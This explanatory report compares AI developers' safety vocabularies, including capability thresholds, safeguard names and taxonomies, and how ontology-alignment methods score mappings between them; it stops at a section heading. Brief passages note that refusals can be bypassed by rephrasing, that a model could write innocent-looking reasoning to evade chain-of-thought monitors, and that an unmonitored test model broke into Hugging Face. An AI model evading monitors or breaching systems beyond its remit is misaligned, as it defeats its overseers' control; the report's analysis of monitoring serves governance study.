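# Harmonizing the safety vocabularies of AI developers: what a common taxonomy gains and loses

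## What are AI safeguards, and what does it mean for two names to match?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Companies that build advanced AI models use many safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users type, restricting who may use a model, and giving committees the power to stop a release. The companies describe these measures in published documents, mostly in their own words, so researchers and regulators who want to compare them have tried to sort the measures into a common taxonomy, a shared set of defined categories. Anyone who builds such a taxonomy has to judge repeatedly whether terms in different documents mean the same thing.

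### Developers, frameworks and safeguards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do, but sources define the boundary differently. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, and includes models that lead only in a specialized domain. A fairly small model with record-setting skill in protein design could count as frontier AI under this definition but not under SB 53.

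Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these frameworks, with titles such as *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic), *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI) and *AGI Readiness Policy* (Magic). Most are built around conditional promises. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to put those safeguards in place before going further. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

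What the safeguards themselves do is easiest to see with a single case. Suppose someone wants instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

- **Training.** The developer can train the model further on chosen examples until it declines such requests. This changes the model itself.
- **Screening.** A content filter is separate software that reads the prompt before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. The model behind the filter may still be quite capable of producing the answer.
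- **Access.** The developer can open the model only to vetted users, so that this person never gets to ask.
- **Organization.** A risk committee with the power to veto a release can keep the model from reaching any user at all.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists refusal training, filtering and vetted access among the examples in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The committee veto comes from *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which sorts several hundred such measures into a taxonomy.

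Sources differ even on the general term and how much it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard in its glossary as a "protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Saeri and colleagues prefer "mitigation" and define it as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". A plan for restoring service after an accident reduces the impact but doesn't prevent the accident, so it fits the wider definition and arguably not the narrower one. The wider definition is more useful for comparing developers, because their frameworks include both measures that prevent harm and measures that reduce its impact.

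None of these measures is reliable alone. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and some attacks defeat filters. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine several independent safeguards so that one still works when another fails. The strength of the combination depends on how many independent safeguards it has, and a reader can't count them without knowing which names refer to the same safeguard.

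### Two naming problems

Developers sometimes use different names for the same kind of safeguard. The reference list of *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, includes several examples. OpenAI's documentation has a page on "guardrails", and Google Cloud's has one on "safety and content filters". The Llama Guard paper describes an "input-output safeguard", and the ShieldGemma paper describes "content moderation". All of these involve screening what goes into a model or what comes out, though the names alone don't establish that the products do exactly the same thing. A reader who searches one company's documents for another company's term may wrongly conclude that a safeguard is missing. A reader may also count one safeguard as two if a company calls it "guardrails" on one page and "content filters" on the next.

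The other problem is that one name can refer to different things. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organizations and society, rather than directly from what models can do. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase for a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which is nearly the reverse, and their glossary includes a note on the difference. A count of documents that "address systemic risk" could therefore group a study of people's overreliance on chatbots with a plan against AI-assisted bioweapons.

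Names of safeguards can also have more than one meaning. Red teaming roughly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but Saeri and colleagues found that authors use the term for different actions and name different actors as responsible. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks.

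A false match occurs when someone treats two terms as equivalent although they mean different things. False matches are probably harder to notice than missed matches, because a shared name gives readers no reason to check whether the meanings differ, whereas a careful reader who sees two unfamiliar names will wonder whether they mean the same thing.

### Five relations between terms

Two terms can be related without meaning the same thing, as "output filter" and "content filter" are, so sorting pairs into "same" and "different" is not enough. We can be more precise by treating each term as the set of all measures that fall under it and comparing the sets. Euzenat does this in *Algebras of Ontology Alignment Relations* (2008) for ontologies, which are vocabularies whose terms are linked by formal statements so that software can draw conclusions from them. The paper uses five basic relations,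 exactly one of which holds between any two non-empty sets. Here, A is the set under the first term and B is the set under the second.

| Relation of A to B | Condition | First term (A) | Second term (B) | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | A = B | prompt and response filters | input and output filters | A prompt is the input and a response is the output |
| Narrower | A lies inside B, and B has more | output filters | input and output filters | Input filters fall only under B |
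| Broader | B lies inside A, and A has more | access limits | access for vetted users only | Usage caps fall only under A |
| Overlapping | A and B share members, and each has others | red teaming by outsiders | testing before release | Outsiders may also attack a model after release, and staff may run their own tests before it |
| Unrelated | A and B share no members | training-data filters | output filters | The first removes documents before training, the second blocks finished answers |

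Calling two names "unrelated" means only that no safeguard belongs to both. Training-data filters and output filters are unrelated in this sense, but they may well serve the same purpose and they share the word "filter", so they are easy to match by mistake.

The documents are often too vague to show which relation holds, so Euzenat's method allows a set of relations as an answer. An engineer who knows only that two terms have something in common can record {equal, narrower, broader, overlapping}, which rules out only "unrelated". The five relations give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers, ranging from a single relation to all five, which means the engineer does not know which one holds.

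The method also shows what follows from chaining two mappings. If A is broader than B, and B overlaps C, then A must be broader than C or overlap it. But if A and C are both narrower than a third term H, they could be equal, unrelated, or anything in between. Suppose H is "access limits". "Identity checks", "usage caps" and "verification of users' identity" are all narrower than H, so they all have the same link to it. Yet "identity checks" has no members in common with "usage caps" and is equal to "verification of users' identity".

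This matters because H is what a common taxonomy supplies. Twelve safety frameworks make 66 pairs, so mapping each framework once to a shared hub vocabulary takes far less work than mapping every pair directly. But filing two safeguards under one heading shows only that they are as similar as the heading requires.

### Merging and typed links

Once somebody has worked out how two terms relate, they can either merge them, replacing both with one shared term, or add a typed link, which keeps both and records the relation between them.

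Merging two terms that mean the same thing loses only the original wording. If their meanings differ, the damage depends on whether the developer's term is narrower or broader than the one that replaces it. If a developer has only output filters and a taxonomist files them under "input and output filters", a reader of the merged table may wrongly conclude that the developer also screens prompts. A typed link marked "narrower" would show that the developer's term covers less than the heading. Replacing a broad term with a narrow one is worse, because the table then contains a specific claim, such as that users are vetted, that the developer never made.

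Typed links are standard practice in health data. HL7 is an organization that maintains standards for exchanging medical records. Its FHIR standard requires each mapping from a source term to a target term to state the relationship between them, or to state that no valid mapping exists. The codes in HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023) are "equivalent", "source is narrower than target", "source is broader than target", "related to" and "not related to". There is no code for overlap, so a coder who knows that two terms overlap must either use "related to", which is defined to mean that the exact relationship is unknown, or add another property to the record to refine the relationship.

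Some of these codes have themselves been merged. HL7's *ConceptMap ConceptMap4to5 ConceptMapRelationship*, a table for converting older codes to current ones, maps both "equal" and "equivalent" to "equivalent". Any distinction coders drew between the two is lost, because nobody can tell from the new code alone which one they chose.

There is still a case for merging, because typed links take more work to make and read, and a regulator with a dozen frameworks to get through may reasonably want one list. Gekker and colleagues argue that without common language, funders, researchers and policymakers risk working in isolation from one another, and the experts they consulted ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues also warn against standardizing too early, because some differences in wording reflect real disagreements about what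 the problem is. They recommend documenting those disagreements instead of trying to define them away.

### How to score a mapping

To score a set of mappings, evaluators need something to compare it with. A reference alignment is the set of mappings that they take as correct. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, give the standard measures:

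- Precision = correct mappings proposed ÷ all mappings proposed
- Recall = correct mappings proposed ÷ all mappings in the reference alignment
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference alignment for two developers' documents has 10 mappings. A program proposes 8, of which 6 are in the reference. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60, so F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. The two wrong proposals are false matches, which lower precision. The four missed mappings, where the program failed to connect different names for one thing, lower recall.

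F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is very low. A program with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only about 0.18. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may be wrong for safeguards if crediting a company with a protection it lacks does more harm than overlooking one it has.

The scores are only as reliable as the reference, which Lushnei and colleagues acknowledge may be imperfect. They can also penalize cautious answers unfairly. If the right relation is "narrower" and a program returns "narrower or equal", the usual scoring counts the answer as wrong, although Euzenat points out that it is only incomplete.

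Where no reference exists, researchers can still ask whether people agree. Coder agreement is how often people who map the same items independently choose the same target. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder picks each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

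Suppose two coders label each of 50 pairs of terms "match" or "no match". They agree on 35 pairs, 20 as "match" and 15 as "no match", so pₒ = 35/50 = 0.70. Of the other 15 pairs, only the first coder chooses "match" on 5, and only the second does on 10. The first coder therefore chooses "match" for 50% of all pairs and the second for 60%. By chance they would agree on (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.50 of the pairs, so κ = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

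The correction matters a lot when most pairs don't match, as is normal when comparing two long documents. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 pairs as matches, and 5 of those pairs are the same. They agree on 90% of all pairs, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is about 0.44, hardly better than in the first example. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the coders are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

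### Why look at medicine, and where the comparison is weak

Hospitals, insurers and researchers have translated between clinical vocabularies for decades and have measured how well people do it. Computer scientists have measured how well software does it through the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, which has run standardized tests of matching programs since 2004, many on biomedical vocabularies. One task that Lushnei and colleagues used involves matching 122,521 entries from SNOMED, a clinical terminology, with 66,919 from the US National Cancer Institute's vocabulary, and has a reference alignment of 18,844 mappings. Work on AI safeguards is much newer and smaller, so these two fields are the natural places to look for error rates.

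The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because diseases exist independently of their names. If two doctors disagree about whether two terms mean the same infection, they can culture the bacterium to check. Developers design and name their own safeguards, so there is no natural kind called "refusal training" that two companies' versions both belong to, and a company can rebuild its filter next month and keep the name. Outsiders usually can't inspect the safeguards either, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about them. Companies also have a commercial interest in how their safeguards sound.

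The contrast with medicine is a matter of degree. The blood pressure that counts as hypertension is a convention among doctors, and many psychiatric diagnoses are partly conventional too. Clinical coding is also harder in one respect, because it means choosing among a hundred thousand codes rather than a few dozen categories of safeguard. So a clinical error rate can't simply be applied to AI. The method still applies, as does a list of the ways trained people and good software make mistakes even when the things they are naming don't change.

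## How far do developers' safety vocabularies differ?

The large developers worry about much the same dangers. METR compared twelve safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that the threats they most often covered were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The companies differ more over how capable a model has to be before it counts as dangerous, who has to be able to misuse it, and what the company must then do. Translating the terms removes only some of these differences.

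### Which versions apply

Several companies have replaced the documents that METR quoted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version in five months. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which METR lists under Google DeepMind, has been at version 3.1 since April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was doing so because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old levels to classify the company's newest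 model. For Microsoft, Meta, Magic and the Emirati company G42, the wording below is what METR quoted in December 2025, and those companies may have revised it since.

Version numbers matter because revisions change the terms that a taxonomy would record. In December 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. The current policy has replaced both. The successor to CBRN-3, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and adds a requirement that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The successor to CBRN-4 is about helping a well-funded team that lacks a world-class specialist, rather than a moderately resourced state programme. Anyone who had copied METR's list into a taxonomy in January would have had two entries with obsolete names and definitions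 by July.

### The biological and chemical thresholds

These thresholds are mostly about "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives someone who wants to cause harm. To compare them, we need to know who gets the help, what kind of weapon it is for, what baseline the company measures it against, and which stages of an attack count.

| Developer and level | Actor | Threat | Baseline | Stage of the attack |
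| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Creating |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Highly dangerous novel threat; for the model alone, a regulated or novel biological threat | None stated | Developing; for the model alone, the full engineering or synthesis cycle |
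| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated | Creating or obtaining, and deploying |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Best AI models of 2023 | Everything from design to deployment |
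| Google, tracked level | Low to medium resourced actors | CBRN attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Development, preparation or execution |
| Google, critical level | Low to medium resourced actors | CBRN attacks with severe harm | No generative AI | Development, preparation or execution |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled actor, such as one with a STEM education; or an expert with a PhD | Known CBRN threat; for the expert, a novel one | None stated | Developing and delivering |
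| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled actor; or an expert | Known CBRN threat; for the expert, a highly dangerous novel one | None stated | Developing and delivering; for the expert, developing |

A recent chemistry graduate who has never run a laboratory would probably be a "novice" to OpenAI, someone with a basic technical background to Anthropic, and "medium-skilled" to Microsoft. These terms describe roughly the same person, so much of the difference here is in wording. But they are easy to mismatch. "Novice" sounds closer to Microsoft's "low-skilled actor", and a taxonomist who paired those two would wrongly equate OpenAI's High level with Microsoft's Critical level.

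Google's wording is harder to translate because it ranks people by their resources rather than their training. A wealthy group of amateurs would rank above a PhD biologist with no money on Google's scale, but below the biologist on a scale based on training. A table of equivalents can't convert between the two scales without information about both resources and training.

The baselines differ in substance. OpenAI measures a model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. These baselines are probably close in practice, since the generative models of 2021 would have given a weapon maker little help. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already provide therefore counts as uplift under OpenAI's and Google's baselines, but not under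 Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

A fixed baseline is useful because it doesn't rise as models improve. If a company compared each new model with those already public, every release would make the next one look less dangerous. But when Google's staff later decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they may consider how capable and well protected other public models are. A model that crosses Google's threshold could therefore need weaker safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has few.

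None of the four companies gives a number for how much help a model must provide to reach its threshold. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's "significantly help" and Microsoft's "meaningful uplift", so two companies could adopt identical wording and still classify most models differently.

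### Which thresholds are equal?

Euzenat's relations can separate differences in substance from differences in wording if each threshold stands for the set of models that would cross it. Two companies' thresholds differ in substance if a model could cross one without crossing the other, and otherwise they differ only in wording.

The next table applies this test to OpenAI's High, Anthropic's non-novel threshold, Google's critical level and Microsoft's High. A model that could guide a science graduate through every step of a catastrophic attack with a known pathogen would presumably cross all four thresholds, so no two of them are unrelated.

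| First and second threshold | Relation of first to second | A model that crosses only the first | A model that crosses only the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Overlapping | Helps a novice make a known agent, but not release it | Helps a group steal and release an existing weapon, but not make one |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Overlapping | Helps a novice make a known agent, but not release it | Helps an engineer build and deliver a radiological weapon |
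| Anthropic and Microsoft | Overlapping | Helps a group steal and release an existing weapon, but not make one | Helps an engineer build and deliver a radiological weapon |
| OpenAI and Google | Narrower or overlapping | Unclear | Helps only with a severe radiological attack |
| Anthropic and Google | Narrower or overlapping | Unclear | Helps only with a severe radiological attack |
| Microsoft and Google | Anything except unrelated | Unclear | Unclear |

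The wording shows that five of the six pairs aren't equal, but it doesn't settle whether the sixth is. Google's rows are uncertain because its threshold depends on "reference scenarios" and on harm at "severe scale". Its glossary defines neither term, so an outsider can't tell whether a novice's homemade toxin would qualify.

These readings are literal, and the people who apply the thresholds may interpret them more loosely. A team at OpenAI that found a model helpful for making a pathogen would almost certainly also consider the pathogen's release. Still, the "and" in Anthropic's "create/obtain and deploy" could decide a borderline case, and merging the two thresholds would remove it.

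The other frameworks that METR quotes also divide the subject differently. Magic has one threshold where OpenAI has two, and it covers both a non-expert making a pandemic agent and an expert making a novel one. G42's threshold covers people with only introductory biology experience, which is less training than a science degree. Meta distinguishes three outcomes, from medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill to novel agents developed by highly skilled groups. Meta also asks whether the AI would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which is a stricter test than whether the AI would help.

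### "High" and "Critical"

The definitions of the levels are a more reliable basis for comparison than their names, because developers define the same name differently. A model might give a PhD biologist meaningful help in developing and delivering a novel weapon that isn't exceptionally dangerous, but be no use to beginners. Microsoft would rate this model High, but it doesn't meet the wording of either of OpenAI's levels. A model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to make and deliver a known biological weapon is Critical at Microsoft. At OpenAI it would only be High, because the weapon isn't new and a person still does the work.

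"Critical" has at least one more meaning. Google calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", but the one for CBRN is closer to OpenAI's High than its Critical, because it requires neither a novel weapon nor a model that works alone. Amazon also calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Meta uses "critical" for the level at which it will stop development if it can't reduce the risk.

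Companies also differ in what they promise to do at each level. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI promises safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. At Google's critical level for misuse, the review of deployment safeguards applies only to releases outside the company, not to internal use or further development, although Google also expects security for the model itself. A table with a single "critical" column would therefore suggest that both companies restrict development at that level, when only OpenAI does.

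Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to keep its existing protections for models past the non-novel threshold whatever other companies do. For the industry, it recommends a standard under which developers must make a strong argument that small groups can't use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for non-novel weapons, but says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. Even an exact quotation of the standard is therefore misleading if it is presented as Anthropic's commitment.

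Companies also differ in what it takes to apply a label. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that staff can investigate before a model reaches them. A model that OpenAI labels "High" may therefore have shown the relevant ability, or its tests may have been inconclusive. This matters a lot to anyone using the labels to judge which company's model is more capable.

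### One company, several names

Vocabularies also vary within companies. OpenAI's governance framework sorts CBRN capabilities into Tiers 1, 2 and 3. Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats its definition of Critical, so only the labels differ. A reader who didn't know this might take Tier 2 for a moderate level, but OpenAI won't release a model at that level without strong safeguards.

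The heading "CBRN" is also misleading because it includes radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI's Tier 2 covers only known biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. A taxonomist who relied on headings would wrongly record a nuclear threshold at Tier 2.

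Anthropic has kept the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) but changed its meaning. It originally meant both a class of models and the safeguards for that class. From October 2024 it meant only the safeguards. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs to describe the protections on its current models, and no longer to define what future models will need. "ASL-3" therefore means something different in an Anthropic document from 2023 than in one from 2026.

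### Names for three safeguards

Developers publish definitions of their thresholds but often give a safeguard only a name and perhaps a short description, so it is harder to tell whether two safeguards work the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use the following terms in their frameworks and safety posts.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Same mechanism? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
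| Screening prompts and outputs | "Classifier guards"; earlier, "real-time prompt and completion classifiers" | "Blocking safeguards"; also "classifiers" | Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Partly: some block an answer, others detect misuse afterwards |
| Training on written principles or policies | Training in line with a public "Constitution" | "Model alignment" | "Safety post-training", "safety fine-tuning", "alignment training" | Unclear: only Anthropic's term refers to a written text |
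| Monitoring a model's reasoning | No separate term in its policy | "Chain of thought monitoring"; also "activation classifiers" | "Chain-of-thought monitoring" | Not always: some monitors read text, others read internal signals |

The fullest description of screening comes from Anthropic (2026), whose page on past versions of its policy includes a plan from October 2024 with several layers. Separate machine-learning models score the user's prompt and the answer while the main model is still writing it, so the system can intervene before the answer is finished. Slower classifiers examine the text in more depth afterwards. In one version, a small model that uses little compute scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone finds a new way around these defences, a response team fixes the vulnerability and retrains the classifiers.

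Only the real-time layer can stop an answer before the user reads it. Google's term, "monitoring and analysis", could cover that layer, the slower one, or both. In its governance framework, OpenAI lists classifiers among its tools for monitoring after launch, alongside human review and investigations. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* lists "blocking safeguards" and "monitoring" separately. So "classifier" may mean a tool that blocks a dangerous answer or one that alerts an investigator the next day. The difference is large for a pathogen recipe, because the user already has the recipe when the alert arrives.

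Access rules also complicate the comparison. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifier guards, so saying that its product has classifier guards doesn't mean they apply to every user.

Developers also describe safety training in different terms. Anthropic says that its public Constitution "shapes and defines" its models, and it checks whether training has departed from that text. Google uses both "safety fine-tuning" and "safety post-training", apparently for the same thing, and uses "alignment training" in connection with the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. Google's terms refer to a stage of training or its purpose, but do not specify whether the trainers work from written principles, examples of good answers, or both. OpenAI's "model alignment" is vaguer still, since it could refer to a training method or to the result.

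The safest mapping places all of these labels under training for safe behaviour and marks Anthropic's as narrower. A heading such as "training on written principles" would imply that Google and OpenAI use a method that isn't in their labels. Anthropic's own vocabulary also contains a false match, because its "Constitutional Classifiers" are filters and belong under screening despite their name.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read those steps for signs of deception or sabotage. Google lists this monitoring among its safeguards and may require it for high-risk uses inside the company. OpenAI's governance framework mentions it mainly as something a dangerous model might evade, and includes the ability to do so in Tier 2 for loss of control.

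In August 2026 OpenAI also announced a different kind of monitor, which Constantin describes as classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) for every token, or fragment of text, it processes. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add roughly 20% to computing costs. A model that had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning might get past a monitor that reads its text but be caught by one that reads its activations. The two methods could also fail together, but sharing the name "monitoring" does not make them the same safeguard.

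Anthropic's policy has no separate term for reading a model's reasoning. Its nearest equivalent is a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The logs might include chains of thought, but the policy doesn't specify this. The lack of a separate term is weak evidence about whether Anthropic reads its models' reasoning.

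Developers that share a mechanism may also apply it to different models. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to have its new monitoring for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what that model could do. A taxonomy entry of "monitoring: yes" would have been accurate for OpenAI in general but not for this model.

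### Why the companies use their own terms

The reasons developers give for some of these choices suggest that many of the differences are deliberate. OpenAI reserves "High" for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that open a new route. Its upper level therefore covers models that enable novel weapons, while Microsoft's also covers models that make known weapons available to less skilled people. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

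Google starts from the harm and works backwards to the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to pick out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. In 2026 it added lower, "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Microsoft, in the passage METR quotes, prefers qualitative levels because understanding of frontier risk is still developing and the company wants flexibility.

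Anthropic moved away from fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback: one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. The change probably makes Anthropic's policy more adaptable but harder to compare with other developers' policies, because comparing arguments takes more judgment than comparing lists.

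Some differences exist because the documents serve different purposes. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements, while OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company says the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

Companies sometimes change their wording only because readers misunderstood it. Anthropic had written of AI compressing two years of progress into one, which it later explained could mean doubling either the progress in what AI systems can do or the productivity of researchers. Those thresholds are very different, because twice the research effort needn't produce twice the progress. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it meant the first. Readers can disagree about a sentence even when they can ask the company what it meant, and someone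 mapping that sentence to a competitor's has even less information.

Google and Anthropic already share a scale in one area, the security of model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. The scale comes from RAND, a research organization. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for its CBRN threshold, and it added the plus sign to indicate extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that can help create novel biological weapons. The scales match only loosely because Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures.

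The shared scale still reveals one disagreement. Anthropic and Google both recommend level 4 for a model that could fully automate their own AI research. Anthropic also recommends level 4 if AI doubles the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely, whereas Google puts substantial acceleration in a separate category and recommends level 3. Anthropic would therefore recommend stronger protection than Google for a model that sped up research this much without replacing the researchers.

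## What have common taxonomies of AI safeguards done with these names?

Two developers refer to RAND's security levels, an outside scale for one kind of safeguard. Most safeguards have no such scale, so researchers and industry groups have sorted them into categories of their own. The taxonomy by Saeri and colleagues is a good place to start because they describe how they made it and other researchers have since extended it.

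### Building the MIT taxonomy

Saeri and colleagues, who work in an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from 13 documents published from 2023 to 2025 that propose lists of safeguards. They chose documents they considered foundational and widely discussed, followed up the references, and looked for work by prominent authors, but did not search systematically. The 13 include a profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guidance from the UK government, the third draft of the EU's code of practice, a California bill and a survey of experts, but no developer's own safety framework.

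The researchers extracted 831 safeguards from these documents into a database. They copied each safeguard's name from its document, or wrote one themselves if the document gave none. NIST's profile supplied 203 safeguards and the UK guidance 170, together 45% of the total, while the EU's draft code supplied only 16. These numbers probably depend more on how finely each document divides its advice than on how much protection it recommends.

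The sorting went as follows:

1. They extracted safeguards by hand from four of the documents and grouped the similar ones.
2. They tried five ways of organizing the groups: by stage of risk management, by stage in the life of an AI system, by who acts, by which risk the safeguard addresses, and by whether it targets the model or human behaviour.
3. They combined the second and fifth of these into a first draft, because that accommodated the largest share of the items.
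4. They sorted the extracted items under the draft, collected those that fitted nowhere, and changed the categories to make room for them.
5. They tested the revised draft on a new document.

They repeated the revision and testing three times and then classified everything. The result has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories | Safeguards | Largest subcategory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
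| Governance and oversight | 7 | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Technical and security | 4 | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Operational process | 6 | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Transparency and accountability | 6 | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Unclassified | – | 16 | – |

A taxonomy organized this way can't show which safeguards protect against which risks. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link safeguards to risks, and Saeri and colleagues describe making that link as a critical next step.

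### The sixteen leftovers

The taxonomy accommodates 815 of the 831 items, or 98%. This is less impressive because the researchers had changed the categories to fit items that didn't belong anywhere. They tested each draft on a new document, which was a partial check, but they don't report how many of the new items fitted. Broad categories also make high coverage easy. Two of them, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", hold 252 items, nearly a third of the database.

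Some of the 16 leftovers were about quality, such as building infrastructure that can grow with demand. Others were about communication, such as "avoiding hype" and testifying to policymakers. Several were about culture. Saeri and colleagues explain that "safety culture" and "company risk culture" describe broad organizational conditions that don't translate easily into separate actions. Omitting culture matters because one of the 13 documents treats safety culture as a core part of managing frontier AI risk.

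At least two leftovers seem to have a different cause. "Apply lifecycle risk controls" covers auditing, red teaming and staged release, which each have a place in the taxonomy. The item presumably fitted nowhere because its source had combined them. "Cost-inducing training for malicious use" means designing a model so that modifying it for harmful purposes costs too much. This technical safeguard appears to meet the definition of model safety engineering, which includes methods that protect models against exploitation.

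### Would other people sort them the same way?

The researchers tried extracting safeguards with large language models and compared the results with an author's manual extraction. The models sometimes invented safeguards, combined several into one, or missed them. Combining is especially troublesome for a taxonomy because nobody can sort two safeguards separately once they are merged. People therefore did the final extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, since an author checked every suggestion.

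Several authors also cross-checked the work for consistency, but they published no figure for coder agreement. We therefore don't know how many of the 815 items another team would put in different categories.

Some developers' promises would probably fit more than one category, judging by the examples on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public website, *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*. Suppose a developer promises to test each model against a capability threshold and to delay release if the model crosses it. The examples for risk management include "risk registers with capability thresholds". Those for safety decision frameworks include "if-then safety protocols" and triggers for pausing deployment, and those for staged deployment include "capability threshold assessments". A coder could reasonably put the promise in any of these three categories, even though conditional promises like it are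 the core of most developers' safety frameworks.

Filters cause the same difficulty. "Input/output filtering systems" is an example of model safety engineering, and "content filtering mechanisms" is an example of content safety controls. A program that blocks dangerous answers fits both descriptions.

### "Risk management" and "red teaming"

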